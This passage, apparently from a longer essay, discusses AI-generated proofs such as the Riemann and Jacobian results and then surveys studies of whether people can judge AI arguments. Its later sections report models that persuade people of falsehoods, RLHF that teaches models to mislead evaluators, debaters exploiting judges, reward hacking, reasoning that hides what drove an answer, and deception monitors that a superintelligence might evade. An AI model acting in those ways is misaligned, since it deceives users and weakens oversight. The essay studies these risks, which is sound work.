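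Number theorists understand the second and third parts well. The difficulty is in the first, which builds the ceiling from chains of about √x linked constructions called theta lifts. Rubinstein has written a 265-page draft guide, with help from three AI systems, to explain the proof in the language of classical number theory. The guide derives the hypothesis from a main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen claims, none of which it proves outright. A reader can see how the thirteen claims would imply the Riemann hypothesis but has to rely on the Lean code for proof of the claims.

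Tao describes a risk with such guides. Human authors tend to slow down and apologise where an argument is hard, which shows readers where to concentrate. AI prose can make the hard and easy steps look equally smooth, so a reader may finish a polished guide feeling that they understand the proof when they have understood little of it.

### What would settle whether people can understand it

A person who understood the proof could do three things that running a checker doesn't require, and one person who could do all three would settle whether humans can understand it. She could give Tao's expert-level talk and answer questions without asking Claude, say which step would fail if someone removed an assumption, and use the theta-lift idea to prove something new. The last would be the strongest evidence. Alpöge expects the method to extend to a still more general version of the hypothesis, so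 having a human carry out that extension would be a good test.

The illustrated guide divides the argument into fourteen components. A weaker success would be for fourteen specialists to each master a different one. The community could then explain every part of the proof, as Hardwig's physicists could together explain their experiment, though perhaps no member would understand the whole.

No comparable evidence would show that people can't understand the proof. Ten years of failing to understand it might mean only that nobody had found the right simplification, and Torres reports that Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years anyway. Logicians have shown that some true statements have no short proof in a given formal system, but no one has shown that the Riemann hypothesis is one of them.

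Rubinstein's list of thirteen claims is the most informative thing to watch for now. If mathematicians prove all of them in terms that other specialists can follow and use, they will have turned the machine's proof into a human one. They will learn something even if they prove only twelve and can't prove the last for years, because they will know which claim depends on the idea they are missing.

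## New discovery or faster search of existing logic

A machine that proves theorems starts from premises people already accept and takes only steps they already allow. This can seem to mean that the machine never finds anything new in kind, and that people can always check a result by tracing it back to the premises that implied it. On this view a superintelligence could surpass us only in speed and memory, which is also what Deutsch thinks. A conclusion beyond our understanding would just be one we hadn't had time to work through.

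The claim covers only conclusions that a machine deduces. It doesn't cover a forecast of next year's inflation or a new theory of disease, because neither follows from premises that everyone accepts. Even in mathematics, where the claim fits best, whether it is true depends on what counts as new.

### Whether deduction gives new information

In a valid deduction, the conclusion can't be false if the premises are true. Many philosophers have measured the information in a statement by the possibilities it rules out. A deduced conclusion rules out nothing that the premises hadn't already ruled out, so by this measure it adds no information, which would mean that nobody learns anything from mathematics. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called the lack of a good answer to this puzzle the "scandal of deduction". He answered the puzzle by distinguishing two kinds of information. Deduction can't increase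 depth information, which takes every consequence of a statement into account, but it can increase surface information, which takes into account only the possibilities that a reasoner can rule out with a limited amount of work.

Complexity theorists can give the same answer in terms of computation. The digits of RSA-2048 already imply its two prime factors, but a person who learned the factors would still gain something, because nobody has enough computing power to find them. Tracing a conclusion back to its premises can take as much computation as finding it.

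Logicians have shown that lemmas, the intermediate results that mathematicians prove once and then reuse, can greatly shorten proofs. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved that any proof in ordinary logic can be rewritten without them. Aryal (2026) explains in *Studying proof data with proof theory* that every formula in the resulting proof is already part of the premises or the conclusion, apart from substitutions. This is about the best support the fast-clerk view could have, but for some theorems a proof with lemmas fits on a few pages, while the shortest one without them would have more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

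If two opposite corners are cut off an uncoloured 8 by 8 board, the remaining 62 squares cannot be covered with 31 dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares. A program can prove this by trying every arrangement. You can also prove it by colouring the squares alternately black and white. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, but every domino covers one of each. Both proofs follow from the same rules, but only the second contains an idea, and it works just as well on a board of a million squares.

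If being implied by the axioms made a result unoriginal, no human theorem would be original either. In the summer of 2026, before releasing a finished paper in combinatorics, Ronnie Cheng gave the problem to an AI system called Danus. *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026) reports that Danus wrote a proof equivalent to Cheng's without having seen it. The axioms imply both results, so being implied by the axioms is no reason to call one proof original and the other routine.

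A more careful sceptic would say that people invented the axioms and definitions, and that machines have only worked with what people gave them. This is a claim about what has happened so far, so evidence can support or refute it.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity, which help clarify what the evidence would have to show. Combination means putting familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as Descartes did when he described curves with equations. Exploration means finding something new within an accepted way of thinking, such as a larger prime than any known before. Transformation means changing the way of thinking itself, so that people can have ideas that made no sense under the old rules, as mathematicians did when they allowed −1 to have a square root.

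People who say that machines only search usually mean that machines combine and explore but never transform. Even with that limit, machines could still do a great deal, since most published human mathematics also combines or explores. Exploring also takes judgment when the space is too large to cover, because the explorer has to choose where to look.

### The Jacobian counterexample

In 1939 the German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller asked a question about maps built from polynomials. Such a map takes a list of numbers and returns a list of the same length, in which each number is a polynomial in the original numbers. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has an easy inverse, which subtracts the square of the second number from the first.

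The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches a tiny region around each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, you can undo the map near that point. The Jacobian conjecture was that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, you can undo the whole map with another polynomial map. With one variable this is easy to prove, because a polynomial with constant non-zero slope is a straight line. With two or more variables, no one could prove it for 87 years.

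On 19 July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample with three variables, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable. It sends (x, y, z) to these three numbers:

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

To refute the conjecture, you need to check two things. One is that two different points go to the same place, since nobody can then work backwards from that place to a single starting point. At (0, 0, −1/4) every term except the first z disappears, and the result is (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, and:

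f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

f₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The point (−1, 3/2, 13/2) goes to the same place too.

The other check is that the determinant is constant. Near the origin the map is roughly (z, y, 2x), whose determinant is −2. Expanding the full determinant shows that all the other terms cancel. This is tedious by hand, but a computer algebra program does it immediately. Within two days of the announcement, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) had also verified the example in Isabelle, a proof assistant independent of Lean.

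Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, could see that the example was correct but said "it would be nice to be able to tell a story" (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). At that point the example looked like a fluke. Three polynomials of degree seven in three variables have a total of 360 coefficients, and their determinant can have 1,329 terms besides the constant one, all of which must be zero. Terence Tao concluded from a count of this kind that nobody was likely to find such a map by brute force.

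### Why the counterexample exists

Tao gave much of the missing story on 21 July in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). It starts from ordinary multiplication of polynomials. Multiply a linear polynomial L by a quadratic polynomial Q and you get a cubic. Now try to go backwards from this one:

(t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3)

L could have been any of the three factors, with Q the product of the other two, so three different pairs give the same cubic. But suppose you know that L was the factor with root 1. If the cubic changes very slightly, its roots move only slightly, and you can still tell which one belongs to L. Multiplication can therefore be reversed for small changes but not overall, which is the behaviour the conjecture ruled out.

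L has two coefficients and Q has three, so the pairs form a five-dimensional space. You can double L and halve Q without changing the product, so Tao removed this freedom with an equation that also guarantees that L and Q share no root. He then required one of the cubic's four coefficients to equal 1, which leaves three to vary. Together, the two equations also reduce the space of pairs from five dimensions to three. Luckily, although this space is curved, polynomial formulas convert it to ordinary three-dimensional space and back. Tao could verify this by calculation, but had no geometric explanation that fully satisfied him.

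Others quickly built on the example. A. Gallagher had found an infinite family of counterexamples the day before Tao wrote. On 23 July David Speyer described the example geometrically, using the tangent lines of a plane curve. Gao (2026) extended this description to every higher dimension in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, with maps that send as many points as you like to a single point. van den Essen (2026) gave a simpler way to find a counterexample in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The conjecture was still open for two variables in November, according to *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026).

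Weinreich objects that Tao's digestion was itself a report of AI-generated thoughts. Tao disclosed only that he had discussed aspects of the problem with a chatbot and used it to confirm several calculations. In any case, a reader can follow the argument about cubics regardless of who thought of it.

The explanation came after the counterexample and doesn't show how Claude found it. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) suggests a mixture of learned intuition and extensive computational search. The counterexample relies on operations mathematicians have used for centuries, multiplying polynomials and comparing their roots. In Boden's terms, it looks like exploration, or perhaps combination, where nobody had thought to look.

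### From 41.6% to 67.2%

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a different type of result. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the relevant zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. Mathematicians had not proved this, but they had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros do. An unreleased version of Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%.

Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies of itself that worked on separate parts of the task. They ran 2,400 commands, tested claims against known zeros and reviewed one another's work. Sumner contributed little besides encouragement.

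The successful argument seems to contain a new idea, even though the process that led to it sounds like search. It combined a recent series of papers, which made an older technique usable without assuming the hypothesis, with a paper that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. Claude put the zeros into a single algebraic expression, positive for those on the line and negative for those off it, and used a general inequality to show how many had to be on the line. James Maynard of Oxford told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide" (*No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*).

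So a combination of known results can also be a new idea, at least by an expert's standards. The 650 failures don't count against it, because human mathematicians also have failed ideas and seldom publish how many. Three weeks later, in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, Lamzouri presented the result to a general mathematical audience in Bonn, so people could evidently learn it.

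### Gowers on wide search

In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (12 August 2026), Gowers asked what large language models' successes had in common. Most of the famous ones were examples or counterexamples, such as the Jacobian map and a disproof of a conjecture about points at unit distance. According to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, a counterexample needs only "a single object, and permission to keep guessing until you have it".

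Gowers attributed the models' success with counterexamples to wide knowledge and the ability to try many approaches that a human would judge unlikely to work, rather than to a special gift for finding them. Experts were often amazed by a solution at first, then decided that a suitable specialist could have found it with the right small hint.

He thought humans still had a better "nose" for which approaches to abandon. Suppose a proof takes 30 decisions with ten options each. That makes 10³⁰ paths, far too many to try. A mathematician who can dismiss eight of the ten options each time has about a billion paths left. A proof with only six decisions has a million paths, and a fast machine can try them all without knowing which to dismiss.

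Gowers expected models to improve quickly. He proposed that a sign of this would be their proving theorems by methods that are new and surprising, are hard to stumble on by accident, and "with hindsight come to seem beautiful and natural". His benchmark was the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which asks how many points can be chosen from a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. The method was unlike anything he had thought of trying, and mathematicians rushed to find other uses for it.

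### Sarnak's AlphaZero Test

Peter Sarnak's test is much harder. As Gamburd describes it, a machine would get only the Ramanujan conjecture as Ramanujan stated it, with no outside data or theory, and would have to determine whether it is true. The conjecture limits the size of the numbers in a sequence that begins 1, −24, 252. Pierre Deligne completed its proof in the 1970s using theories that did not exist in Ramanujan's day. Sarnak named the test after AlphaZero, which learned chess without human games, and predicted that a machine would fail.

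Failure would prove little, since no human has passed such a test either. Even Deligne could draw on the published work of others. But a machine that passed would have had to invent something like the missing theories itself, which would be a very clear case of transformation.

### What the autumn proofs changed

Gowers's pattern soon stopped holding. In October an AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had worked through the proof. The proof of the full hypothesis followed in November. Both proofs establish that something holds in every case, so nobody could have found them by guessing at a single object.

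It is too early to say whether the Riemann proof passes Gowers's test of method, because a method can't seem natural with hindsight until people have understood it. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search towards a setting where two ideas might work together, which again sounds like combination.

In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's brute-force chess and writes that the proof apparently needed no new kind of mathematics. Zador is not a mathematician and generated his map of the proof automatically. He also recalls that Tao had expected such a problem to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Claude may still have found a new connection. Yates instead suggests a comparison with move 37, which astonished Go experts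 when the program AlphaGo played it in 2016.

None of these systems took Sarnak's test, since all of them had learned from human mathematics. Gamburd compared the system behind OpenAI's September proof to Stockfish, a chess engine that builds on human theory, and the comparison seems to fit the later proofs too. Sarnak had warned that if a machine passed the test, people would know that important statements were true without understanding why, but this has happened with the Riemann hypothesis without a machine passing.

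### What Aryal measured

Another way to look for ideas in a proof is to measure how much its lemmas contribute. Aryal compiled 96 of the 524 projects in OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics and compared them with Mathlib, which human contributors wrote and polished over several years. He examined the full derivations that Lean checks, because comparing the text mostly picked up differences in naming.

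| Measure | OpenAI's library | Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs that are larger with their intermediate claims than without them | 40% | 13% |
| Share of possible shortening achieved | 31% | 73% |
| The same share, in proofs that call no automation | 55% | 86% |

Proving each repeated piece once and reusing it can shorten a proof. Where this could save 1,000 steps, a typical human author would save about 730 and the AI about 310. Part of the gap comes from automated tactics, which write long stretches of proof on command. When Aryal set these aside, he found that the AI's proofs were no more compressible than Mathlib's.

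The AI's proofs therefore contain many lemmas that add little, which is consistent with a system that keeps going until the checker accepts. The proofs may still contain new ideas, since a proof's originality doesn't depend on how polished it is. People working with an AI can also remove much of the waste afterwards, as the rewriting of the Riemann proof showed.

### Why the difference matters for checking

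The Jacobian counterexample was easy to check because the map and its three points were a short certificate. Search often produces short certificates, since a searcher needs a quick way to recognise success. But not every example comes with one. On 23 August Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, a consistent way of labelling its points with complex numbers. A 1996 paper had asserted that no such structure could exist. Quanta Magazine reports that Alpöge's paper, written with Claude, ran to nearly 100 pages and that experts expected to need some time to check it.

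A new concept causes much more trouble for checking when it appears in a conclusion than when it appears only inside a proof. Inside a proof, Lean can unfold the definition and check each step, and nobody has to learn what the concept is for. But suppose a machine's conclusion was that every polynomial map of some kind is "balanced", a word it had defined in 5,000 lines. Lean could confirm the theorem, but you would have to learn the concept before you could say what the theorem meant or whether it mattered.

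Outside mathematics there may be no checker. If a machine explained an illness with a concept that no doctor had, doctors could still test its predictions about who would fall ill. But until they learned the concept, they couldn't judge whether the machine had applied it correctly to a particular patient. People can check a deduction in principle, as the fast-clerk view holds, but that doesn't help them check a conclusion whose terms they haven't learned.

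### What would show a new concept

Novelty is hard to establish from a machine's output alone because, as Gowers points out, an idea that looks original may come from the training data. He suggests testing weaker models that developers have partly shielded from the mathematical literature. If such a model produced the cap-set method without having seen it or anything like it, copying would be an implausible explanation.

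Reuse would also be good evidence. Mathematicians expect a concept to shorten proofs in several unrelated fields, whereas a definition needed for only one proof may be a technical convenience. Aryal's methods could measure how much shorter the proofs become. The evidence would be stronger still if people who had learned the concept used it, without the machine's help, to solve problems they couldn't solve before.

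Asking a good question might also show that a machine can discover something new. Buzzard told Roytburg in July that machines' questions were "either boring or obviously true or obviously false". In the same interview he doubted that AI could yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, and within two months OpenAI had published one of 166 pages. His verdict on questions may not last either. If mathematicians spent years on a conjecture that a machine had posed in terms it had defined, it would be hard to argue that the machine had only searched among ideas people already had.

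## Whether human judges can tell sound reasoning from persuasive reasoning

When a conclusion comes with no certificate and no program can check it, people may have to read the argument and judge whether it is sound. This check works only if sound arguments convince people more often than unsound ones, even when the machine argues better than its readers do.

### How much it means to be persuaded

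*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can tell sound reasoning from persuasive reasoning on questions with known answers. People answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser who had been told to argue for a particular answer, true or false. In one experiment, the adviser was either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-5. On the last question, the adviser always disagreed with the person's first answer. Human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% of the time when arguing for a falsehood. GPT-5 persuaded them 78% of the time when arguing for the truth and 63% of the time when arguing for a falsehood.

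Suppose an adviser is as likely to argue for a falsehood as for the truth, and you find yourself persuaded. The chance that the adviser was arguing for the truth is:

GPT-5: 0.78 / (0.78 + 0.63) ≈ 0.55

H: 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.33) ≈ 0.66

Being persuaded by GPT-5 was therefore hardly better evidence than a coin toss. The comparison is rough, since only 263 people made the final decisions, and the difference between GPT-5 and the human advisers could be due to chance. But the formula shows why a persuader who could convince anyone of anything would be worrying. It would succeed 100% of the time with both truths and falsehoods, so being convinced by it would be no evidence that its claim was true.

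Knowing an adviser's track record can help. In another of the experiments, 420 students received either a conversation with an AI or a one-line hint that stated an answer without any argument. The AI's first four answers were either all right or all wrong, and only some students learned the correct answers as they went along. On the last question, the AI argued against a correct answer that the student had given with about 95% confidence. The hint changed the minds of 17% of students, and the conversation changed the minds of 42%. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer after a conversation.

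| The AI's first four answers | Students who learned the correct answers | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who never learned the correct answers trusted an adviser that had always been wrong at least as much as one that had always been right. Learning the correct answers protected students from the bad adviser, but made them more vulnerable when the good adviser gave a wrong answer. A machine that was honest only when people could check it would benefit from the trust this feedback builds.

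The students had some ability to tell when the AI was right. On the first four questions, when the AI disagreed with students who got no feedback, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. The bare hints were no more persuasive when right than when wrong, so the conversations seem to have helped people notice bad arguments. But the students already felt confident about these questions. In two earlier experiments, Jones and colleagues found that right answers were no more persuasive than wrong ones on the questions people were least sure about, which are more like the questions people would bring to a superintelligence.

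### Debate in front of human judges

A judge may do better if a second machine argues the other side. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early experiments, which had mixed results. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges could not, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the results. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when the debaters had no extra information, debate did not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone. A superintelligence would have an advantage in ability as well as information, so Khan's result covers only part of the problem.

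Carro and colleagues then ran their own experiments with 507 people and a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. The judges chose between two statements on an unfamiliar scientific topic, such as mirror life, before and after reading the arguments. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer and the judge could ask it questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

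This is encouraging, but the debate group started ten points lower, below the accuracy of guessing, so it had more room to improve. It finished only nine points ahead, and with about a hundred people in each of the five conditions, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The judges' confidence gave some indication of who was right. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, judges were right 61% of the time after reading the debate, but those at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time. Taking a vote among several judges raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, while having them discuss the debate afterwards added nothing.

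Weaker AI systems would be cheaper judges, but debate does not always make them more accurate. In the same study, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% and lowered Gemma-3-4B's from 72% to 48%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A superintelligent critic would meet that condition, but the judge would still have to recognise a good criticism.

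In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to read a debate about a detective story and pick the culprit from two suspects. In most debates, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early framing of the case meant to stay in readers' minds. These rhetorical tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was accusing the right person. Liu and colleagues used only tricks that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so typical rhetoric might have a smaller effect.

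People picked the real culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing him spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order, but the order was fixed for each of the four stories, so two of the stories may have been easier. Average accuracy was about 52%, barely better than guessing. Among people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Focusing on evidence may help, or better judges may be more likely to do it.

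### AI against expert persuaders

AI systems already persuade better in text conversations than the best humans researchers have tested. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, then rated it again. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, moved ratings by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something neutral, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the last experiment, AI increased donations to Save the Children more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

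Coaching from the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve the debaters' results. But when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and writing speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. These limits reduced the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People who heard a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to think their partner had made things up.

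In these experiments, people mostly failed to notice when the factual claims supporting a view were false. The experiments don't show how often an AI can talk people into a false conclusion, because nobody could mark a view on British policy as right or wrong. Among people who rated the policies again five to ten months later, the persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) used questions with right answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than human persuaders at leading people to correct answers, but DeepSeek v3 was not. The AI systems' advantage over human persuaders was more consistent when they were leading people to wrong answers.

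### Training machines to win approval

Developers train many models partly on human ratings, so a model can learn whatever wins raters' approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that such training taught models to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers rewarded a model only when its answer was correct or its program passed every test. The model became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, its explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure. A model can evidently learn either to be right or to be convincing without learning the other.

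Researchers have since tried rewarding models for winning debates, and Carro and colleagues describe two results from 2026. Wells and colleagues trained debaters against a weaker AI judge. This improved accuracy on mathematical problems but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers intended, than a standard method that relies on an AI's ratings.

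### Showing readers the machine's reasoning

Many AI systems show users the reasoning that comes before an answer, or a summary of it. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, measured how this affects people who have information the AI lacks. They had 752 people play hiring managers. For each of 40 candidates, participants made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again. For the last 20, they also had a rating of the candidate's personality, which mattered more than anything else and which they knew the AI did not have.

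On those last 20 candidates, people who saw only the AI's recommendation agreed with it 77.3% of the time, and people who also saw its full reasoning agreed 81.7%. The personality rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points in the first group and 15.0 in the second. A shorter version of the reasoning increased agreement almost as much. These effects are small, but people knew the reasoning left out the most important fact, so it should not have made them more willing to agree.

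*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why this happens, but no new experiment. It proposes that displayed reasoning makes a system look like a mind at work, and that people who also believe this mind is superior to theirs will defer to it. The paper does not claim that displayed reasoning always increases deference. It mentions an earlier study in which an AI's explanation contradicted known medical facts, and some participants responded that "the model must know something I don't".

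Other evidence is more favourable. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates exam problems in science and mathematics that were too hard for most of them. Each person saw eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and judged whether each was right. The percentages below follow from the precision and recall figures in the paper.

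| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the AI's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, seeing the full reasoning made people much more likely to accept right answers and hardly more likely to accept wrong ones, so the study's description of reasoning traces as persuasive but not informative seems too harsh. Seeing arguments on both sides helped people most in rejecting wrong answers. But each condition had only 25 people, so differences of a few points mean little.

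People are not good at choosing which explanations will help them. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people compared six ways of presenting an AI's reasoning, some of which contained planted errors. They preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but found errors more easily in plain step-by-step reasoning. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), when answers were complicated, people relied more on the AI if it explained itself, but were somewhat more accurate if they had the source document instead. Experience with AI may help. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people who had used AI before were less likely to switch to the AI's wrong answers when they saw a written explanation than when they saw other formats.

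### Reasoning that did not produce the answer

A model may not have reached its answer through the reasoning it displays. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines stated reasoning as faithful if the question affects the answer through that reasoning, and unfaithful if the model takes a shortcut from question to answer that bypasses it.

Researchers can look for shortcuts by adding a hint to the question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. According to the survey in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), models frequently base their answers on a hint but don't mention it in their reasoning. Another test is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the answer probably didn't depend on the reasoning. *Position* (2026) describes a test that changes the factor a model cited as decisive in its explanation. If a model's stated reason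 for refusing a loan is that the applicant's income was too low, it should approve the loan when the income is much higher.

Faithfulness varies with the model and the task, according to *Lie to Me* (2026), and a model's private drafts may be more faithful than the text it shows users. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* notes that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. This is mildly encouraging for very hard problems, which a model may be unable to solve without writing out its steps. But the paper also notes that models sometimes keep writing long after they have reached an answer.

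An unfaithful explanation can still be a good argument, and if you can check every step, it doesn't matter how the machine reached its conclusion. Faithfulness matters when you can't check every step and are using the argument to infer what the machine was doing. Even then, as Lack and colleagues point out, an explanation can faithfully describe how the machine made a mistake.

### Examining the reasoner instead of the argument

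Researchers might avoid relying on a model's own account by studying its internal activity directly, an approach called interpretability. Anthropic's interpretability team writes on its *Transformer Circuits Thread* that "nobody really knows how [large language models] work internally". Jack Lindsey, a member of the team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. The team was having more success translating internal activity into text, and Anthropic already used monitors based on this work, but the team did not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Neel Nanda describes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* how his team moved to "a more pragmatic vision", in which researchers test their methods on safety problems in today's models.

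Even an imperfect monitor could be useful. Suppose a machine tries to deceive people in 100 of 10,000 answers, and a monitor flags 90% of the deceptive answers and 5% of the honest ones. It will flag 90 deceptive answers and 495 honest ones, so most of its alarms will be false. But only 10 of the 9,415 answers it passes will be deceptive, which reduces the chance that an answer people receive is deceptive from 1% to about 0.1%.

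Researchers would have difficulty verifying that the monitor catches 90% of deceptive answers, because they can test it only on deceptions they know about, such as ones they have told a model to attempt. A superintelligence's own deceptions might involve different internal activity. If the monitor works by translating internal activity into text, researchers also have to show that the translation is accurate. Even a monitor that caught every deception would miss honest mistakes. To catch those, people would need to know whether the machine's reasoning was sound.

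### Why an explanation is not a check

People can often follow an explanation without being able to check it, because checking usually takes information that the explanation doesn't contain. For example, most people can follow the false explanation that summer is warm because the Earth is closer to the sun. The Earth is actually farthest from the sun in early July. You could read the explanation many times without discovering the error, but you could reject it at once if you knew that Australia has its summer in January.

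Anyone who would believe a machine as long as it gave an explanation people could follow could be misled. In the experiment with 420 students, a false answer was far more persuasive when the AI argued for it than when it gave only a hint. Explaining itself would therefore help a machine mislead people. The demand for transmissible reasons is stricter because it requires listeners to be able to judge the reasons, but people can easily mistake following an argument for judging it. They need something to test the argument against, such as the correct answers to earlier questions, the original documents or an opponent who is looking for mistakes.

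### An experiment on how far judgement reaches

None of these experiments shows how human judgement changes as the gap in ability between the arguer and the judge grows. Carro and colleagues, for example, used the same AI debater for all their human judges. To measure the effect, researchers would need questions whose answers they knew but the judges could not work out, such as the results of unpublished laboratory experiments. Similar groups of judges would then hear from models ranging from weaker than the judges to the strongest available, all trained to win. Each model would argue for the right answer half the time. Some judges would see only its answer, some would read an explanation, and others would read a debate. No judge would get feedback until the end.

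The important measure would be how much more often judges accepted right answers than wrong ones. In Jones and colleagues' comparison, this difference was 32 percentage points for human advisers and 15 for GPT-5. If the difference shrank towards zero for explanations as models improved, but held steady for debates, that would be good evidence that debate can help people judge questions beyond their own ability. If it shrank for both, people would have to rely on certificates and real-world tests.

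The experiment would need about 1,500 judges in each condition, roughly fifteen times as many as Carro and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of telling 60% accuracy from 55% by the usual statistical standard. It could not include a superintelligence, but researchers could repeat it with each new generation of models. If the difference fell from 30 points to 20 and then to 10, they would have some warning before people's judgements became worthless.

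## Moral and political conclusions

Researchers can measure how well people judge a machine's arguments when the researchers already know the right answers. Nobody has a list of right answers to questions about what we ought to do. Suppose a machine with an excellent record in medicine, economics and forecasting advises a government to pick a thousand healthy citizens by lot each year and kill them. Almost everyone finds this abhorrent, but the machine says that the policy is right and that no human could follow the reasons.

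Whether to defer to a superhuman adviser on a moral question depends partly on what kind of claim it makes. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagined a phone app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions. You could rely on it only for facts, such as whether an animal can suffer. You could also ask it which of your own values should win in a hard case, as a believer might ask a priest whether he should lie to spare his parents' feelings. Or you could adopt a value from it that you had never held. Howell sees little wrong with relying on the app for facts and is most troubled by borrowing a value. Suppose an adviser says that certain killings are right. If it means that they would stop an epidemic, doctors could investigate. The case is harder if everyone agrees on the facts and the adviser still says that the killings are right.

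### The case for deferring

Bostrom considered giving a superintelligence the goal of doing whatever is morally right and letting it work out what that is. In *Choosing the criteria for choosing*, a chapter of *Superintelligence*, he notes that no ethical theory is supported by most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. Medieval crowds watched torture as entertainment, sixteenth-century Parisians burned cats, and slavery was lawful in the American South until the 1860s. Bostrom thinks it very likely that we are still making at least one grave moral mistake. If so, a better moral judge would sometimes reach conclusions that shock us, and we would learn little from it if we accepted only those we already agreed with.

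In *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, Bostrom (2006) wrote that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit". If ethics also depends on feelings or on what people commit themselves to, greater intelligence may not be enough to surpass humans.

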